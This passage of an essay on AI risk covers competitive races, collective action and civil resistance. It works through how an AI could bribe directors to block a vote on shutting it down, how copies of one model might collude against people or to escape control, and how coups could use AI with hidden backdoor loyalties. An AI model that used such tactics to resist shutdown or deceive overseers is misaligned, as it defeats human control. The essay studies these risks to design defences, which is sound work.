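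Carl Shulman, who also took part, doubted that governments would let this happen. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion, so he thought a handful of governments could force everyone to slow down. If they had honest AI advisers, they would be told that they were about to die along with everybody else. Critch still put the chance of extinction through such a race between cultures at 10% or more this century, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

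Christiano seems right that the story needs AI systems that are at least somewhat misaligned. Critch is right that competition could explain why boards would put up with such systems. The researcher Rohin Shah thought the story would no longer be very plausible if people largely fixed either the misalignment or the competition, and Critch agreed. That is more hopeful than the story itself, because people need to succeed at only one of two difficult tasks.

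Boards do not seem to be preparing for the coordination problem. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined how the world's largest companies are responding to AI risks. Of the 21 top-100 companies in one sector, 11 had responded to the risk of fraud and 10 to discrimination, but none to the dangers of competition or of AI systems interacting with each other. The study rated the sector as highly or extremely vulnerable to both dangers. A company can check its own software for discrimination, but it can't end a race by itself, so this is roughly what we would expect from a collective action problem.

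### Buying off the people at the switch

The boards in Critch's story gradually become dependent without anyone planning it. A capable AI system might also deliberately set people against each other, and game theory shows that this can take surprisingly few resources.

Suppose nine directors are voting on whether to switch off an AI system, and five votes will keep it running. Each director will lose 10 if it continues. The system promises 1 to anyone who votes to keep it running, or 11 if that person's vote is decisive.

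| Votes to keep it among the other eight | Payoff from voting to switch it off | Payoff from voting to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly four | 0 | 1 (11 − 10) |
| Five or more | −10 | −9 |

Each director is always 1 better off voting to keep the system, so all nine do. No single vote is then decisive, so the system never has to pay anyone 11. It pays 9 in total for a result that costs the directors 90. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó proved a general version of this in "Bribing Voters" (2007), a paper about buying committee votes. Instead of money, the system could offer a better service, useful information or help with a director's career.

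The trick depends on whether the system can keep its promises and see how people vote. A secret ballot would make the trick much harder. The directors could also agree beforehand to dismiss anyone who took a payment.

Changing the voting rule would help too. If any one director could switch the system off, directors would not need to act together to stop it. Each vote would be decisive when the others wanted to keep the system, so it would have to pay every director more than 10. The drawback is that a director might switch it off by mistake. If each director had a 1% chance of doing so in a given month, the system would be shut down by mistake in about 9% of months. That might be acceptable for most dangerous machines.

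This shows that a strategic AI could exploit a badly designed committee, but not that any AI would try. Researchers could test fairly directly whether a model would try by giving it several overseers, letting it write to each privately, and telling it that they will soon vote on whether to replace it.

### Can AI systems cooperate with each other?

There may be many powerful AI systems, and they could have collective action problems of their own. "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (2025), by Lewis Hammond and many colleagues, distinguishes systems that share a goal but fail to coordinate, systems that fight because their goals differ, and systems that cooperate when people don't want them to.

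Even obedient AI systems might fight wars. Critch imagines countries whose AI systems deter attacks by threatening instant retaliation, until a false alarm sets off a war that is over before anyone can intervene. In the discussion of his story, Shulman objected that an AI capable of running a country's defences should be able to predict this and warn its leaders. Another participant replied that leaders might trust a system with military bargaining because it was brilliant at other things. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world where several people each control an obedient superintelligence. They might keep the peace for a while but probably not indefinitely, and the essay expresses the hope that leaders will foresee this and agree to stop development.

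If AI systems are misaligned, their failure to cooperate with each other could protect us. A system that plans to escape human control may need help from others, as a mutineer does, and one of them might gain more by reporting the plan than by joining it. If ten systems had to act together and each independently had a 90% chance of joining, all ten would join only about 35% of the time.

But AI systems may not make their choices independently of each other. Most of Hofstadter's friends defected in his prisoner's dilemma, and they were not alike enough for cooperation to be the better choice, even under evidential decision theory. Two copies of the same model in the same situation often would be alike enough. Copies could therefore cooperate in cases where people would not, including against people.

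"Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, gives evidence that even simple programs can learn to collude. In a simulated market, pricing programs learned, without communicating, to charge more than competitive prices and to punish each other for price cuts, much as the soldiers in the quiet trenches answered a shot. The Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?* links to further work by economists on AI agents that fix prices and divide up markets. Settling on a high price is easier than planning an escape, but these programs were also far less capable than current models. People who hope that AI systems will keep each other in check should probably not rely on many copies of one model.

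### A gardener nobody can dismiss

Alexander's Gardener would solve the problem of many competing systems by putting one of them in charge. Alexander compares it to an absolute monarch, who has already won every competition and so doesn't have to sacrifice anything to win the next. Several readers objected that a real king has to keep his generals and officials loyal, and competes with other kings and with anyone who wants his throne. A superintelligence might not need generals, so the comparison may fit it better than it fits any king.

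Alexander acknowledges that central control risks another Stalin, and calls the choice between tyranny and destructive competition a hard problem. In "When 'Yang' Goes Wrong" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that Alexander still ends by choosing a single controller as the only way out. Carlsmith takes the danger from AI seriously, but he notes that people who want to control everything for the sake of their own goals bear an uncomfortable resemblance to the AI that people fear. Societies have learned from bitter experience to distrust anyone who seeks that much power, even with good intentions, and have developed individual rights and checks on power for this reason.

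The Gardener would also have to be impossible to remove. If some group could remove it, that group could restart the competition, and others would have to prepare for that. So if the Gardener's values turned out to be slightly wrong, people would be in the position described in the numbered argument, except that even refusing together would no longer help.

Carlsmith points out that the case for taking this risk depends on unanswered questions, such as how much of a disadvantage being good is and how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate. If decent competitors lose only slightly, as Christiano's calculation suggests, then taxes, treaties and laws against particular abuses might be enough to protect them, and these don't require one ruler for everything. The naval treaties limited battleships for fourteen years while their members kept competing in trade, and any government could give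 notice and leave.

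## Does refusal still work when an institution needs fewer people?

Alexander's Gardener would be hard to remove from power partly because it would not need anybody's help. Every human ruler has needed other people, if only to guard the door while they slept.

Around 1548 a French teenager, Étienne de La Boétie, built a theory of power on this weakness in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He wrote that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own. His subjects supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them, grow the crops he takes, and raise the sons he sends to war. La Boétie argued that they could therefore bring him down without attacking him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, and the tyrant would fall like a great statue whose pedestal has been pulled away.

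La Boétie was baffled that a million people would put up with one man, and he thought no word was vile enough for their vice. But he was writing as though a nation could decide like a single person, when a subject who stops serving alone has to face everyone who still serves. He gives a better explanation later in the essay. Five or six people profit directly from the tyrant, six hundred profit from serving them, and six thousand profit from serving the six hundred. A tyrant therefore needs passive obedience from most people and active help from a much smaller number.

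The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed this into a theory of how to remove governments. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that a ruler's power comes from things that other people supply and can withhold, such as labour, skills, money and the ability to punish. He listed 198 ways of resisting, from rude gestures to general strikes. The social scientist Brian Martin objected in "Gene Sharp's Theory of Power" (1989) that dividing society into rulers and subjects leaves out systems such as markets and bureaucracies, where most people give some orders and take others. This criticism is fair, but it applies least to a dictator ordering soldiers to shoot.

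### The record of civil resistance

Civil resistance means struggling against a government without weapons, through strikes, boycotts, protests and refusal to cooperate. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its aim within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the result. 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

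Stephan and Chenoweth's explanation is close to La Boétie's. They argue that more people will join an unarmed movement and that soldiers are more reluctant to shoot at it. Among campaigns that met violent repression, large-scale disobedience by the security forces more than quadrupled the chance of success. But contrary to what Stephan and Chenoweth expected, nonviolent campaigns were not clearly better than violent ones at producing this disobedience.

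Stephan and Chenoweth's list probably leaves out many failed nonviolent campaigns. People notice a failed armed revolt because of the deaths, but a peaceful campaign that the police break up in its first week may go unrecorded. Stephan and Chenoweth called this the major limitation of their study and asked experts to look for missing cases. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq later identified 13 more in South America. According to Dworschak's *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023), eleven of them were nonviolent, and only three of those eleven succeeded.

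Missing cases alone probably don't explain the gap between 53% and 26%, because that would take about one unrecorded failure for every nonviolent campaign on the list. But people may also choose nonviolence in situations where any campaign would have a good chance of succeeding. When Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for such differences in a 2011 book with the same title, the advantage of nonviolence became much less certain. Dworschak found that adding an average of one failed nonviolent campaign to the data was enough to overturn the book's main statistical result.

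Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, also found that the book had misreported some results in its own favour. They conclude that comparisons between countries give no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective than violent ones, but add that this isn't evidence that nonviolence backfires. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) puts the nonviolent success rate at 48% after adding overlooked campaigns and others from the nineteenth century. The critics have badly weakened the claim that nonviolence works better than violence, but even on their figures unarmed people have often brought down governments.

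Nonviolent campaigns succeed less often now. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) counted 96 new nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, more than in any earlier decade on record. Yet fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded, compared with as many as 65% in the 1990s. Violent campaigns did worse, at 8%. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, says that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010. The lab's figure and the 34% may measure different things, because a movement can bring down a ruler and still not get a democracy.

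Chenoweth thinks the main cause is a change in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of a country's population in the 1990s but 1.3% after 2010. Organisers can now use social media to fill a square within days, but they often have no plan for what to do next, and they rely on marches when a strike would do more damage. More than half of the recent movements also had a violent fringe, which gives a government an excuse for harsh repression.

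Others put more blame on governments. Breza Maksimovic, who works for a Belgrade organisation that trains activists, and Jamila Raqib, who runs the institution Sharp founded, argue in Review of Democracy's *Outpaced by Autocrats?* (2026) that nonviolent action still works but that governments have studied it and movements have fallen behind. *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, a 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, likewise describes the theory as outdated rather than broken.

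### Who has to refuse

Unlike a march, which shows a government how many people oppose it, a strike takes away something the government needs. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to make the government close the border with mainland China because of the coronavirus. The government closed all but three of the crossings. The strikers were far fewer than the marchers in Hong Kong the year before, but nobody else could do their jobs during an epidemic. Chenoweth points out that strikes by such workers are very hard to break without a public backlash.

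People can overestimate how hard they are to replace. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike illegally. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and the government kept a reduced flight schedule running with supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike.

A government can also replace the people it expects to refuse. Bahrain had recruited many of its police and soldiers from abroad. When a mostly peaceful movement challenged the monarchy in 2011, Saudi Arabia also sent troops. The foreign recruits and Saudi troops had few relatives among the protesters. The movement failed, although a large part of the population took part.

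In "Nonviolence and the Case of the Extremely Ruthless Opponent" (1994), the political scientist Ralph Summy argued that an opponent's ruthlessness matters less than whether he depends on the people resisting him. This helps explain why passive resistance is weak against an invader who wants land without its inhabitants. But dependence isn't enough, since slave owners depended completely on their slaves' work and used violence to get it. Refusal is effective when a ruler needs people and cannot easily replace them or force them to work.

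### A battlefield without soldiers

Friedman ends his essay on why soldiers run away by imagining a battlefield of robots, where all the problems are technical. A general would not have to worry about cowardice or burn bridges to stop his army from retreating, because robots would not try to save themselves. In 1984 Friedman expected the conflict between the soldier and the army to last as long as the human brain controlled weapons better than anything else of its size.

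If armies could fight with machines alone, generals would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing to fight, and a war could take place even if everyone stayed at home. Armies are a long way from this. Russia and Ukraine use drones on an enormous scale, yet Ukraine was still desperately short of soldiers in 2026.

Refusal could stop working well before armies need no people. Suppose a ruler has 1,500 guards and needs 1,000 of them to control the capital. Three hundred of the guards are fanatics who will obey any order, and the other 1,200 might refuse. Machines then take over part of the guards' work.

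| Share of the work machines do | Guards he needs | Non-fanatics he needs | Refusals that would stop him |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 700 | 501 |
| 30% | 700 | 400 | 801 |
| 50% | 500 | 200 | 1,001 |
| 70% | 300 | 0 | No number is enough |

When machines do 70% of the work, he still needs 300 people, but he can rely on the fanatics and ignore everyone else. Mutiny becomes harder long before that, since twice as many guards must refuse when machines do half the work.

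This assumes that he knows who the fanatics are, which he may not if people hide their opinions. If he chose 300 guards at random, only about 60 of them would be fanatics, and a single refusal would leave him short. Partial automation could then make him more vulnerable than before, because he would depend on a few people who could bring him down without organising a crowd. AI might help him here too, if it could detect from people's messages and behaviour who was only pretending to be loyal.

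### Why states look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people influence governments and economies in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions need their work and so have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

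A state depends on its people for taxes, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Governments built schools because they wanted skilled workers, and extended political rights because they wanted willing soldiers. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, partly because many of those who had fought in the First World War could not vote.

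A government might look after people without caring about them, because doing so raises its revenue. Suppose it takes 30% of what each worker produces. Educating a worker costs it 10 a year and raises the worker's output by 50. That brings in 15 more in tax, so the treasury gains 5. If AI can do most skilled work, education might raise output by only 20. The extra tax is then 6, and the treasury loses 4. Although the children would matter as much as before, a government that cared only about revenue would close the school.

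Kulveit and colleagues expect the same thing to happen in the economy. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI takes over the work, people will have less to spend, and companies may sell more to each other and less to them. At worst, people could no longer afford land, energy or food, even while the economy grew quickly.

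All of this can happen without any AI system planning it or disobeying anyone. Companies adopt AI because their competitors do, as in Critch's production web, and governments adopt it because they fear their rivals. People might try to use one institution to protect themselves from another, but this can make them more dependent. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people no longer need wages, but the state can threaten to stop paying them and they have little to threaten it with in return. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this. They suggest that governments start by measuring it, for instance by tracking what share of output comes from AI and how many major business decisions AI makes.

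Their best evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can pay soldiers and powerful families to stay loyal. The political scientist Michael Ross found in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011). They followed countries over many decades and found that relying more on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil in 1969 and has remained one, so a state can go on serving people after it stops depending on their taxes. But Norway still needs people to work as judges, police and soldiers, and AI might replace people in those jobs.

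### A coup with fewer accomplices

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force. Within three hours, 190 members of parliament got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

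Anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed helpers, and each helper can refuse, delay or warn somebody. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and planners, a very small group might seize power without their help. "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen.

A head of state could commission AI systems that obey their leader above the law. A president might replace reluctant officials first and automate part of the army later, citing efficiency each time. Alternatively, a developer could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems sold to the army or the civil service seemed to work normally until they received an order to help with a coup. If those systems then helped to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A small group inside a company or government might also be the only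 people with access to the most capable AI. They could use it to plan a coup, break into computer networks or design weapons without needing a large staff, any of whom might reveal the work.

The argument requires AI much more reliable and capable than a coup's organisers would need if everyone else did nothing, because other units might resist and the organisers would still have to govern afterwards. But coups often succeed because people who could resist think the plotters have already won, and a small automated force that took the capital overnight without hesitating would give that impression.

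### What machines still need

A ruler who replaced people with machines would still need other people to supply chips, electricity and spare parts, and to make repairs. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. If nine of the ten jobs in a factory are automated, the workers who do the tenth can still stop production. Their refusal could matter more than it did before, because much more output now depends on them.

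This gives some people a great deal of power for a while, but perhaps not the people who most need it. A crowd facing armed robots in one country can't rely on engineers in another to go on strike, and chips already installed would keep working for years. A few hundred technicians are easier to pay, watch or threaten than a whole workforce. If they do strike, their employer has a strong reason to automate the tenth job next.

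*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, points out that the scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a weakness, because strikes, accidents or new laws could interrupt the process. But interruptions would protect people less if each lasted only until the next AI model.

Voters and owners would also keep their legal rights. Retired people neither work nor serve in the army, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Shareholders who do no work can still dismiss a chief executive. People could therefore control an automated economy through elections and shares even if nobody needed their labour.

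But legal rights depend on somebody enforcing them. An election removes a president because officials count the votes and the army obeys the winner. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less as politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what the laws mean. Owners' rights may also matter less if their companies make decisions too quickly for anyone to check. So it would make sense for people to settle the rules for automated police and armies while those institutions still need people, who will have less to bargain with later.

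### Machines that refuse

Perhaps AI systems could refuse in place of the people they replace. In "Law-Following AI" (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", which would be perfectly loyal to an employer and have no fear of prison. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise want developers to train AI systems not to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving one small group control of the most powerful systems.

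Anthropic adopted a version of this idea in January 2026 in "Claude's Constitution", which sets out how its models should behave. It says that people who seized power illegitimately used to need many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure of power, even if Anthropic makes the request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude may decline to take part but should not resist legitimate efforts to correct it or switch it off. Anthropic wrote the document for the models it offers to the public and says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

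Refusal by copies of one model would also work differently from refusal by soldiers. If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 5% chance of refusing an unlawful order, about 50 will refuse. If 20 refusals are enough to stop the operation, it will almost certainly fail. But if 1,000 copies of one model all make the same choice, and there is a 5% chance that they refuse, the operation will go ahead 95% of the time. If stopping it took 200 refusals, the soldiers would almost never stop it, while the copies still would 5% of the time. An army that used several models from different developers would be less likely to obey a terrible order unanimously.

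Soldiers can keep their reasons for refusing to themselves, and a general can't remove their consciences overnight, but the owner of an AI system can often change whether it refuses. In "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one pattern from the internal activity of 13 chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Those models were much weaker than today's, but whoever has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can usually retrain it, so a ruler who controlled the weights could order a version that didn't refuse.

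For now, developers make most of these decisions, and governments can look for another developer, as the US Defense Department did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to gain a veto over military operations. This is a reasonable worry about an unelected private company, but a government that writes the rules alone could write them to allow the orders it expects to give. A legislature could instead pass a public list of orders that every military AI system must refuse, and let courts and independent inspectors test the systems against it. People would still have to enforce the law, including against the government that owned the machines.
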